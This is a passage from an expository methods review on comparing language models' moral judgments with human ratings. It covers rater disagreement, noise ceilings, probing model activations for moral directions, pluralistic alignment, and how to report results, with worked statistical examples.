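If moral views vary too much within demographic groups, researchers can group people by those views instead. Davani and colleagues had raters fill in a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. A clustering algorithm sorted raters with similar answers into six groups, none of which coincided with a region.

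The researchers then compared how much people in a group agreed with one another about offensive comments and how much they agreed with outsiders. They divided the first figure by the second, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with one another. One moral group, whose members cared little about purity, had the highest ratio of any group, at 1.46. It was the only one of the six moral groups that was clearly more cohesive than chance would predict, and another, at 0.75, was clearly less cohesive. Six of the eight regions had ratios clearly above 1, from 1.15 to 1.36. Region was therefore a more dependable guide than moral group to what people found offensive, even though agreement within every region was low.

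Part of the difficulty may be that the questionnaire sorted people by how readily they agree with statements. One group agreed most with the statements on all six concerns, and another agreed least on most of them. Like some raters' severity, this pattern may not reflect a real difference in morals.

Researchers could instead group people by their ratings of the items themselves. This is closer to what they want to know, but a clustering algorithm will return groups even if none exist. Suppose individual ratings of an act follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.35 points, as in the American scenarios. Splitting the raters into a stricter and a more lenient half produces two groups whose averages differ by about 2.2 points. If all the variation came from people's inconsistency, the gap would vanish when the same groups rated the act again. If 40% of the variation came from inconsistency,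 as on the most divided pair of kidney patients, a gap of about 1.3 points would remain. That would not show that there are two camps, because splitting any smooth range of opinion in half produces such a gap.

Two checks help separate real groups from noise. Researchers can form the groups using half of the items and see whether the members still agree with one another on the other half. They can also shuffle each item's ratings among the raters, which keeps the item's average and spread but removes any consistent outlook a rater has across items, and run the same algorithm on the shuffled data. Members of real groups should agree with one another more than members of the shuffled groups do. The comparison with a model should then use only ratings that played no part in forming the groups, and each group still needs its own noise ceiling. Without these precautions, a model that predicts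 everyone equally well could seem to match one group best just because that group's ratings were the least noisy.

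## What models' internal representations track

A language model may have information about an item that its answers don't show. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can search these for patterns that might reflect people's average moral verdict, the spread of their opinions or the views of a particular group.

### A moral direction in BERT

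An influential early search used BERT, a language model from 2018. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a moral direction in its embeddings as follows:

1. They chose verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" to cover bad, neutral and good actions.
2. They put each verb into several question templates, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the embeddings of the resulting questions.
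3. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most. They took this as the moral direction, m.
4. They scored any other phrase by projecting its embedding u onto this direction, so that score = u · m = Σ uₖmₖ.
5. They divided every score by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people", so that scores ran from −1 to 1.

The calculation used no human ratings, but it still depended on human judgment in the choice of verbs. The first component explained 25.64% of the variation among the chosen verbs. With random sets of verbs, the first component explained 14.73% on average, and the resulting scores correlated at most moderately with people's judgments.

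The researchers then asked people 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I steal money?" BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online raters. The direction also identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 pairs from another dataset.

Disagreement between raters does little to explain why the correlations were not higher. For the 26 questions whose scores the paper lists, the noise ceiling is about 0.99 even with 29 students, because a clear majority of students gave the same answer to most of these questions.

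### What a score of zero means

Schramowski and colleagues converted the share p of people who said yes into a score of 2p − 1. A score of 1 means everyone said yes, −1 means nobody did, and 0 means the panel split evenly. A human score near zero therefore means the panel was divided, while a phrase may score near zero on the moral direction because the act is neutral.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how serious people consider an act to be. Stealing money and killing people both scored −1.0 among the students, since practically all of them said no to both. BERT scored stealing money at −0.7 and killing people at −1.0. A model that rates killing as worse than theft can correlate less with these human scores, even though the students would surely have made the same distinction on a graded scale.

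The 26 listed questions allow a rough check of whether BERT's scores reflect how much people agree with one another. The scores correlate at 0.90 with the students' scores and 0.85 with the online raters'. Their distances from zero, ignoring sign, correlate at only 0.19 and −0.11. On these examples, the direction separates acts that people favour from acts they oppose, but it barely tracks how many people dissent. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the full set might show a somewhat stronger relation.

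| Action | BERT | Students | Online raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

On eating meat, the students split evenly, while about 90% of the online raters said yes. This difference is far larger than chance would explain, since the standard error of the students' score is only about 0.19. BERT's score of −0.6 matches neither the students' even split nor the online raters' majority. It is close to BERT's score for eating humans (−0.7), so the direction may reflect the words more than the act.

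If the two panels were weighted equally, 70% of people would say yes to eating meat, and the variance of their answers would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gap between the panels accounts for 0.04 of this, and disagreement within them for the other 0.17. Panel membership would therefore explain only about a fifth of the variance. The panels look interchangeable in their overall correlations of 0.78 and 0.79, which don't show the gap between the panels or the disagreement within them.

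Killing time shows the opposite problem, that a neutral act can look controversial because a yes-or-no question offers no way to call it neutral. The online raters were almost evenly split on killing time, but presumably not because half of them had a moral objection. Some people would say no because they think you shouldn't waste time, and others because they see no reason to say yes to an act that is merely permissible.

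### Twenty-three newer models

The largest recent study, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Its human judgments come from a dataset described in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). Online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For each rule, a worker identified the action, marked how bad or good it is under the rule, from −2 to 2, and estimated what share of people would agree with that judgment, from 0 (under 1%) to 4 (over 90%).

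Li and colleagues multiplied the two numbers to measure how typical an action is of a moral category such as care or harm:

typicality = (|judgment| / 2) × (estimated agreement / 4)

Li and colleagues averaged the activations for the most typical actions in each category to get a prototype, then checked whether more typical actions lay closer to it. The rank correlations between closeness and typicality averaged 0.37 over all models and categories, and none exceeded 0.55, even though the researchers used the best layer each time. They also trained linear probes to predict an action's scores in all ten categories from its activations. The probes did best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an R² of 0.26 overall and 0.34 for care and harm. The researchers conclude that current models do not organise moral concepts in the graded way that people do.

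The labels are a weak basis for that conclusion. Forbes and colleagues told the workers to transcribe the judgment in the rule, not to give their own. The agreement figure is a worker's guess about how far other people agree. Li and colleagues describe a typicality near 1 as marking an action that "annotators both judged extreme and agreed upon", but they kept only entries that a single worker had labelled.

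Multiplying the two numbers also mixes severity with division:

| Judgment of the action | Estimated agreement | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad (−2) | About half (2) | 0.5 |
| Bad (−1) | Over 90% (4) | 0.5 |
| OK (0) | About half (2) | 0 |
| OK (0) | Over 90% (4) | 0 |
| Very good (2) | Under 1% (0) | 0 |

Three of Forbes and colleagues' examples would get a typicality of zero: "It's okay to have an abortion", a controversial rule; "Murdering people is great", a rule that almost nobody accepts; and wearing clothes, an action that is simply OK. Even a probe that predicted these labels perfectly would not show which of the three divides people. Forbes and colleagues had multiplied the same two scales for a chart, but noted that it was only an illustration, not a basis for quantitative claims.

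### How reliable one worker's label is

As explained earlier, even a perfect probe's R² cannot be expected to exceed the reliability of the labels. When each label comes from one worker, that limit is the reliability of a single rating. Li and colleagues do not report this reliability, and it cannot be estimated from entries that only one worker labeled. Without it, an R² of 0.26 is hard to interpret.

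| Reliability of the labels | Share of explainable variance that the probe explains | Implied correlation with noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.57 |

If reliability is 0.3, the probe recovers nearly all the variation that is predictable from the text, and the low R² mostly reflects noisy labels. If reliability is 0.8, the probe misses about two thirds of the predictable variation, and Li and colleagues are right to call the correspondence weak. The typicality correlations are equally ambiguous, because their ceiling would be about 0.55 with a reliability of 0.3, just above the highest correlation in the study, and about 0.89 with a reliability of 0.8.

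New ratings of some of the same actions give a rough idea of the reliability. In *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 612 volunteers rated 300 actions from the dataset on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 among people from English-speaking countries, which suggests a single-rating reliability of about 0.5. Alpha was lower for most other groups of countries, down to 0.20 for the African-Islamic group. However, the volunteers gave their own verdicts, and the researchers had picked only actions whose original label indicated that about half of people would agree.

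A second estimate from the same data uses the original labels, which correlated at 0.76 with the mean ratings of people from English-speaking countries. With about 28 ratings per action, the means have a reliability of about 0.97, so the public's true average rating could explain about 0.76² / 0.97, or 60%, of the variance in the labels. The cap on R² for these judgments is therefore at least about 0.6. The cap could be lower for a single worker's label, because Santy and colleagues averaged the original labels when an action had several.

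These figures cover only the judgment, and the other components of the typicality score are probably noisier. Galarnyk and colleagues found that raters agreed no better than chance when they estimated how many people would accept a rule. Forbes and colleagues found that women and city dwellers tended to expect more agreement than other workers. The moral foundations corpora show that raters also disagree about which moral foundation applies, and that choice determines which of the ten scores is above zero.

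A further limit, unrelated to the raters, may come from how Li and colleagues recorded actions that involved two foundations. They turned each such action into two records. If each record kept only its own foundation's score, as their formula implies, the same text had two different correct answers, and no probe could match both.

The reliability of the full label is therefore probably below 0.6, and the best probe may recover half or more of what is predictable, so the study does not show that the models lack graded moral concepts. Forbes and colleagues collected data that could settle how reliable the label is, since 50 workers labelled each of 400 rules, but they used the data to compare demographic groups and did not report a reliability.

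The study also found that models order bad acts by typicality better than good ones, with correlations on average 0.10 higher for vices than for virtues. The models may represent wrongdoing in finer detail, but noisy labels would also produce this gap if workers labelled bad acts more consistently than good ones.

Label noise has less effect on the positions of the prototypes, because each is an average over many actions. The prototypes for authority and subversion pointed in similar directions in 21 of the 23 models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). This might mean that the models fail to separate respect from defiance, as Li and colleagues suggest. The prototypes might also be similar because they share a topic, as obeying a boss and defying a boss do.

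### Separating severity from division

In the invented table at the start, the white lie and eating meat have the same average verdict, but people disagree more about eating meat. A score that ranks acts only by their average verdict must give both the same value, so it cannot also reflect the difference in disagreement. This is why the output layer that Lourie and colleagues built for SCRUPLES needs more than one number per item.

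This limit applies to the score, and the model may still contain the missing information. A model's activations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the moral direction is only one of many directions in that space. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations on a small open model. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The moral directions overlapped somewhat but were far from identical, so a single moral direction leaves out much of what the model distinguishes.

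Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set one moral foundation against another, and concludes that the model represents moral tension itself. Only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane formed by the directions of its two foundations, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes most of the rest to the particular conflict. Some of the rest is probably noise, because each probe had 2,049 parameters and only about 32 training texts. The probes also compared dilemmas with neutral sentences, so they could succeed by detecting any moral content.

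Even a clean measure of moral tension would not measure how much people disagree. A language model wrote the dilemmas, and nobody rated them. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The text describes a conflict between care and authority, but most readers might side with the nurse. The students, however, split about evenly on "eating meat", a phrase that describes no conflict.

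### What researchers have found about disagreement

Some studies have looked inside models for information about how opinions vary on subjects other than morality. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model represents demographic identity, cites earlier work in which linear probes recovered the opinion distributions of different groups better than the model's own answers did. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) found that activations contain information about people's political preferences that the model's outputs do not fully reflect. Both results suggest that the poor forecasts of disagreement described in earlier sections could come from how a model answers rather than from a lack of information.

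Other researchers train models to predict disagreement directly from a text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, describes systems that predict either a single disagreement score or the full distribution of responses. Their success shows that the text contains clues to disagreement, but not that a language model represented those clues before this training.

No published study seems to have probed a language model's activations for how much people disagree about moral items. Suitable data may already exist. *SChem_Disagreement*, by Wan, Kim and Kang, provides a version of Social Chemistry 101 with labels for disagreement between raters.

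### A test with two probes

Severity and division need separate targets. Ni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models' answers, recommending separate evaluations for predicting the majority label and predicting disagreement. For activations, a test could build on the one proposed earlier for models' forecasts:

1. Collect items that many people have rated on a graded scale. Calculate each item's mean from one half of its raters and its standard deviation from the other half.
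2. Match the items on extremity. For every level of the mean rating, include some items on which raters cluster and some on which they are far apart.
3. Train one probe to predict the mean and another to predict the standard deviation, using activations from the same layer.
4. Test both probes on new items, with ratings from people who took no part in the training data.
5. Divide each probe's correlation by its own noise ceiling.

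A test of whether a probe detects disagreement needs to compare items with similar average ratings, because ratings vary less near the ends of a scale. A linear probe cannot measure extremity from the moral direction alone, since extremity is high at both ends and a linear score rises towards only one. But other directions may respond to strong words such as "murder" and "rescue", and a probe could use these to predict a small spread in ratings without any information about disagreement. The test also needs new raters, because a probe could otherwise fit the quirks of one panel.

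The ceilings differ because a standard deviation is harder to estimate than a mean. For ratings that roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the sampling variance of a mean from n raters is σ²/n, and that of a standard deviation is about σ²/[2(n − 1)]. The second is smaller, but true standard deviations also vary far less between items than true means do, so sampling error obscures more of the real differences. The table is based on the assumptions that σ is typically 1.37 points, as in the new scenarios of Dillion and colleagues, that the population means have a variance of 0.5, and that the true standard deviations vary by about 0.2 points between items.

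| Raters behind each figure | Ceiling for the mean | Ceiling for the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With ten raters, a perfect probe for spread would reach only 0.53, and a researcher who ignored this ceiling might conclude that the model's representations contain little information about disagreement. It takes about 90 raters to measure the spread as reliably as 14 raters measure the mean. Choosing items whose spreads differ more would reduce the number needed.

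If the model represents severity and division separately, the probe for spread should identify the divisive items among those with the same mean, and the probe for the mean should not. If neither probe can, the activations probably contain no linear information about division beyond what the average verdict implies. Falk and Lapesa found that texts with more sentences drew more disagreement, so a simple comparison probe given only features such as text length would help rule out the possibility that the spread probe is merely detecting those features.

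The same design could test whether a probe can predict the difference between two groups' mean ratings, such as those of the students and the online raters on eating meat. Sampling error in both means affects this difference, so each group needs a large panel.

### What a probe can extract and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the information affects the model's output. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about probe accuracy in general. The probe is a separate program that researchers train on human ratings, so it may rely on a pattern that the model does not use. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that high accuracy may come from surface features that happen to accompany a concept.

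That paper tries to connect internal patterns with behaviour. It found that models gave less stable answers when their internal representations of different ethical frameworks conflicted. This link is better evidence than accuracy alone, but a confusing text could cause both the conflict and the instability.

Researchers can learn more by adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it processes a text and checking whether its answers change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions on the directions for moral foundations changed models' moral behaviour in predictable ways, so the models seem to use some of the moral information that researchers can extract.

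The same method could test whether a model uses a particular direction to represent how much people disagree. Researchers would push the activations along that direction and ask the model what share of people would choose each rating. If the model does use it this way, the forecast should widen while its average stays about the same. Pushing equally far in random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model. The researchers should also check the model's own repeated verdicts, because a model might use the information when it forecasts other people's ratings and still give the same verdict every time.

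## Choosing and reporting a measure when people are divided

The right way to score a model depends on why researchers want it to match people's judgments. Some treat the majority's judgment as evidence of what is morally right, some want a model to represent the disagreement, and some only want to predict what people will say.

### The majority as evidence

If moral questions have correct answers, a group may be more likely to find them than one person is. The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that supports this idea. Suppose the members of a panel choose between two verdicts, each has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the panel and approaches 1. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 101-person panel is right about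 98% of the time. On this view, people who dissent from the correct answer are mistaken, and the best target is the majority label of a very large panel.

When the competence condition fails, a majority can be much less accurate than its individual members. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time.

Independence is hard to satisfy, even among people who never speak to one another. They may still share evidence, a language and ways of thinking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such common causes make their errors correlate. Considering only questions on which the shared influences are the same can restore independence, but those influences will mislead people on some of those questions, and the competence condition then fails.

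Suppose shared influences point people the right way on 80% of moral questions, where each person is right with probability 0.7, and mislead them on the other 20%, where the probability is 0.3. One person is right 62% of the time. The majority of a very large panel is right about 80% of the time, and adding more people won't raise that figure because the majority is almost always wrong on the other 20%. The majority is still better evidence than one person's opinion, but scoring a model against it would penalize correct verdicts on those questions.

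The theorem also requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote. The encyclopedia entry points out that this standard could be a norm that a society had already settled on, and need not be a moral fact independent of all human opinion.

### Disagreement as something to represent

Many moral disagreements do not look like errors on either side. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could reflect them:

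- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable. Asked about eating meat, the model would set out the main positions. Researchers can measure how many of the reasonable answers a response covers, and whether it includes unreasonable ones.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a perspective that someone has specified, such as a religion or an ethical theory. The measure is how faithfully the answer follows from that perspective.
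- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The measure is a distance between response distributions.

The first suits a chatbot that gives advice, the second a product that users customise, and the third a simulation of a population. Sorensen and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of each. With the first, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice makes fringe views seem as well supported as mainstream ones. The researchers suggest that a model could avoid this by also stating how much support each answer has. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype. A model that copies a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should copy.

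Steerability is difficult to judge from verdicts alone, because a model can reach the verdicts a policy requires without applying the values behind it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that apply organisations' policies, found that models in one domain had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

### Forecasting what people say

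A psychologist choosing scenarios for an experiment needs a model that predicts how participants will respond, even if the model lacks good moral judgment. Predicting responses is the least controversial target because what people say is a matter of fact, and new ratings can test the forecast. The researcher can forecast the mean rating, the response distribution or a particular group's view, depending on the purpose. The main requirement is that the raters in the test resemble the people whose answers the researcher wants to predict.

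### Three scores for the same act

Suppose 60% of a population would call an act wrong. Three hypothetical models each give their own verdict on the act many times, then estimate what share of the population would call it wrong.

| Model | Matches the majority | Distance of its own answers from the public's | Error of its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always "wrong", estimates 95% | Always | 0.40 | 0.35 |
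| B: "wrong" in 60% of answers, estimates 85% | 60% of the time | 0 | 0.25 |
| C: always "not wrong", estimates 60% | Never | 0.60 | 0 |

Each model is the best on exactly one measure. If a study reported only one measure, its choice would determine which model appeared to capture human morality best.

No column measures whether the act is wrong. If the act is marrying someone of another race, in a society where 60% of people disapprove, C has the right verdict but the worst score in two of the first three columns, because it never matches the majority and its answers are furthest from the public's. Even on Condorcet's view, agreement with the majority is only evidence that a verdict is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on conditions that the ratings cannot confirm.

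### Verdicts and moral competence

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, go further and argue that matching verdicts is a poor test of moral competence. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' judgments with some reference standard, while only 10 asked whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On most moral problems of any complexity, reasonable people disagree.
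2. Turning their judgments into one standard requires a method of aggregation, and different methods give different standards.
3. No method is clearly the right one, and the aggregated judgments may contradict one another.
4. So a mismatch with the standard does not show that a model has judged badly.

The contradiction in the third step can arise even when each of three raters is consistent. Suppose they judge a doctor who withholds a diagnosis, and all agree that withholding it is wrong only if it both harms the patient and goes against the patient's wishes.

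| | Harmful? | Against the patient's wishes? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that accepts the raters' principle and applies it consistently can match at most two of the three majority labels.

Snoswell and colleagues also object that almost all the papers used short scenarios that already pick out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested how much it helps in *Discerning What Matters*. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from a group that includes some of the same researchers, GPT-4o scored higher than non-experts on four of five measures when the scenarios came from published datasets. When new scenarios mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided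 moral language, several models did worse than people. The new scenarios were also less likely to have been in the training data, which may have contributed to the drop. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This is closer to how people judge one another's competence. The reasons matter even to someone who cares only about verdicts, because a model that reaches acceptable verdicts for bad reasons may fail on new cases. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, May and researchers from Google DeepMind similarly argue in *Nature* that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

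The argument is weaker on clear cases, as Snoswell and colleagues accept. It also leaves open who decides the range of acceptable verdicts. Ratings can help set that range, since a verdict that almost nobody shares needs an unusually good defence, but popularity alone cannot determine which verdicts are acceptable. The argument is not an objection to forecasting what people will say, because their answers are then the ground truth.

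### What to report

Whatever the target, readers need enough information to separate the model's errors from the raters' disagreement. A study that compares a model with human ratings should therefore:

1. Describe the raters, how many judged each item, and whether the same people judged every item. A mean rating estimates the average of the population the raters came from, and the design determines which statistics apply. For verdicts, Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when a larger panel sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when it does not.
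2. Give the reliability of the mean and the noise ceiling, with intervals. Both are estimates, and any error in them carries over into the corrected correlation. If the number of raters is odd, an estimate based on variances is preferable to one based on split halves, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* advises for repeated brain recordings.
3. Give the raw correlation beside the corrected one. The raw figure describes the data, and the corrected figure is an inference from them.
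4. Report the absolute error and how much of the scale the model uses, because a correlation cannot detect exaggerated ratings.
5. Break the results down by consensus level, because clear cases can hide failures on contested ones.
6. If the model forecasts response distributions, compare its distance from the ratings with the distance between two human panels. Sampling noise keeps both above zero.
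7. Divide each group's correlation by that group's own ceiling, so that a small panel does not look like bias.

Which number a paper reports can considerably change a reader's impression. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared how vision models and human brains represent street scenes. The best model's correlation with the average brain data was 0.39, or 0.46 after correction. The same result can also be expressed as 51% of a ceiling calculated in a different way, or as 21% of the reliable variance.

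### A worked study

Suppose a researcher collects ratings of 100 acts on a scale from −4 to 4. Eight people rate each act, with a different eight for every act, all drawn at random from the same country's adults. The single-rating reliability is 0.30, and a model's scores correlate at 0.80 with the mean ratings. The main figures are:

reliability of the mean = (8 × 0.30) / (1 + 7 × 0.30) = 2.40 / 3.10 = 0.774

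noise ceiling = √0.774 = 0.880

corrected correlation = 0.80 / 0.880 = 0.909

share of explainable variance = 0.80² / 0.774 = 0.83

The researcher calculates an interval around the raw correlation with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. Here z is 1.099 and its standard error is 1/√(100 − 3), or 0.102. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting the results back to correlations gives a 95% interval from 0.716 to 0.861.

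The interval for the reliability comes from the ratio of the variance between acts to the variance within them, F = 1/(1 − 0.774) = 4.43. With 100 acts and eight ratings of each, the F distribution puts the limits of this ratio at 4.43/1.33 = 3.34 and 4.43 × 1.37 = 6.07. Since the reliability is 1 − 1/F, it lies between 0.70 and 0.84, and the ceiling lies between 0.837 and 0.914.

A common interval for the corrected correlation treats the ceiling as exactly known:

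0.909 ± 1.96 × (1 − 0.80²) / (√99 × 0.880) = 0.909 ± 0.081

This gives 0.83 to 0.99, which is probably too narrow. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, tested such intervals on simulated data with samples of 50 to 400. On average, they contained the true value only 82% of the time instead of 95%, and they were reliable only with samples of 400. The researcher can get a more cautious range by dividing the lowest plausible raw correlation by the highest plausible ceiling (0.716/0.914 = 0.78) and the highest plausible raw correlation by the lowest plausible ceiling (0.861/0.837 = 1.03). With the individual ratings, the researcher could get a better interval by resampling the acts many times and recalculating the raw correlation and the ceiling each time.

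The upper limit is above 1 because the estimates contain sampling error, which can also push a corrected correlation itself above 1. In Moss's example, 488 schoolchildren completed two questionnaires about self-image. The scores correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected value was 0.57/√(0.56 × 0.55) = 1.03. Moss's interval runs from 0.84 to 1, so the two questionnaires may not measure the same thing.

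For the absolute error, suppose the population means of the acts have a variance of 0.90, and ratings of the same act a variance of 2.10. (These give the single-rating reliability of 0.90/3.00 = 0.30.) Sampling error adds 2.10/8 = 0.26 to the variance of the mean ratings, which is therefore 1.16, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The model's scores have the same average as people's but a standard deviation of 1.60. Its mean squared error is then

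1.60² + 1.16 − 2 × 0.80 × 1.60 × 1.08 = 0.96

of which 0.26 is the raters' sampling error and 0.70 the model's own. When the model scores one act a point higher than another, people's mean rating is only 0.80 × 1.08/1.60 = 0.54 points higher on average. Shrinking the model's scores by that factor would cut its own error to (1 − 0.80²) × 1.16 − 0.26 = 0.16, so most of the error is exaggeration.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is worth reporting agreement separately for each level of human consensus. In one dataset, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority labels and Claude 3 Sonnet's labels, so the model appeared to do as well as a person. But on items where all five people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among the people and 0.83 between the majority and the model.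 Where at most three agreed, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the majority and the model.

Some of this contrast is automatic, because selecting unanimous items makes the human figure 1.00 by definition. Majority labels are also less noisy than single ratings, which favours the model in the overall comparison. But the model disagreed with all five people on 11% of the unanimous items, and label noise can explain very little of that. Elangovan and colleagues found that even random labels can seem to perform well on disputed items. When two raters disagree, their agreement is zero, and a random third label's agreement with them cannot be lower.

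The researcher with eight raters per act cannot sort the acts by disagreement in this way. The standard deviation of eight ratings is typically off by about 1.45/√14 = 0.39 points. If the true standard deviations differ by only about 0.2 points from act to act, sorting by the observed ones would mostly reflect chance. Suppose instead that the researcher had chosen 20 of the acts in advance because they were public controversies, and that their population means have a variance of only 0.10. Among these acts, the reliability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.26) = 0.28 and the ceiling is 0.53. If the model's correlation is 0.25, the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.62. This range includes both zero and the ceiling, so the model could be useless on these acts or nearly perfect.

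Suppose the model also estimates what share of people would rate each act below zero, and misses the panels' shares by 0.17 on average. If people typically split 70 to 30, even a perfect forecast of the population's share would miss the share in a panel of eight by about 0.8 × √(0.21/8) = 0.13. Two panels of eight would differ by about 0.8 × √(0.42/8) = 0.18, so the model is about as close to the panel as a second panel would be. The squares of independent errors add, so the model typically misses the population's share by roughly √(0.17² − 0.13²) = 0.11.

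Suppose five of each act's raters are under 50 and three are older, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.3 in both groups. The model correlates at 0.75 with the younger group's means and 0.68 with the older group's. The ceilings are √(1.5/2.2) = 0.83 for the younger group and √(0.9/1.6) = 0.75 for the older group. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.91 for both groups, so there is no sign that the model matches younger people better.

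A careful author might write:

> The model's ratings correlated at 0.80 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.86) with the mean ratings of eight adults per act. Given an estimated noise ceiling of 0.88 (0.84 to 0.91), this suggests a correlation of about 0.91 (0.78 to 1) with the population's average ratings. However, the model's ratings were too extreme, and the data cannot show how well it ranks the 20 controversial acts.

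The model reached 91% of the ceiling, which is the score of a perfect predictor. It would be a mistake to call this 91% of human performance, because the expected correlation between one more person from the same population and the mean ratings is only √(0.30 × 0.774) = 0.48.

### What the correction cannot do

A low ceiling can make a weak model look good. Suppose the reliability of the mean is 0.10, so the ceiling is 0.32, and a model correlates at 0.28 with the ratings of 100 items, which is 89% of the ceiling. The confidence interval for the raw correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.45, so even if the ceiling were known exactly, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on when researchers can correct measurements that come from models, warns that the correction fails when the estimated reliability is near zero. If the best model reaches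 a low ceiling, it makes sense to collect better data, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends for brain research.

The ratio also gives researchers no reason to recruit more raters. In the worked study, using one rater per act instead of eight would lower the model's expected correlation to 0.50 and the ceiling to 0.55, but the ratio would still be 0.91. Only the raw correlation and the wider interval would show how much weaker the evidence was.

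The correction also cannot remove errors that raters share. *Measured or Real?* explains that the correction assumes the noise averages out to zero for every item. If a misleading phrase makes all eight raters imagine the wrong situation, they will agree, and the calculation will count their mistake as signal. The common causes that undermine Condorcet's theorem have the same effect. A prejudice that everyone in the population shares raises the reliability of the ratings, and a model that reproduces it gets a higher score.

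A ratio close to 1 is also weak evidence that a model predicts contested items well. In the worked study, the population means have a variance of 0.90 over all 100 acts but only 0.10 among the 20 controversial ones. If both sets have the same average, the variance among the other 80 acts is 1.10. A model that predicted those 80 perfectly and gave every controversial act that average score would have a correlation of √(0.80 × 1.10/0.90) = 0.99 with the population means. If it instead ranked the controversial acts in exactly the reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.96.

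Results for subsets can expose such failures where the data are good enough. The speech-quality model that Cumlin examined reached 92% of the ceiling over the whole dataset, but only 76% on clean recordings (0.621 against a ceiling of 0.816). For the controversial acts, the researcher would need more raters to raise the ceiling and more acts to narrow the interval. With 200 controversial acts and 30 raters for each, the ceiling would be about 0.77. A model whose true correlation was 0.5 would be expected to score 0.38, and sampling error would rarely hide the difference between that model and a perfect predictor.
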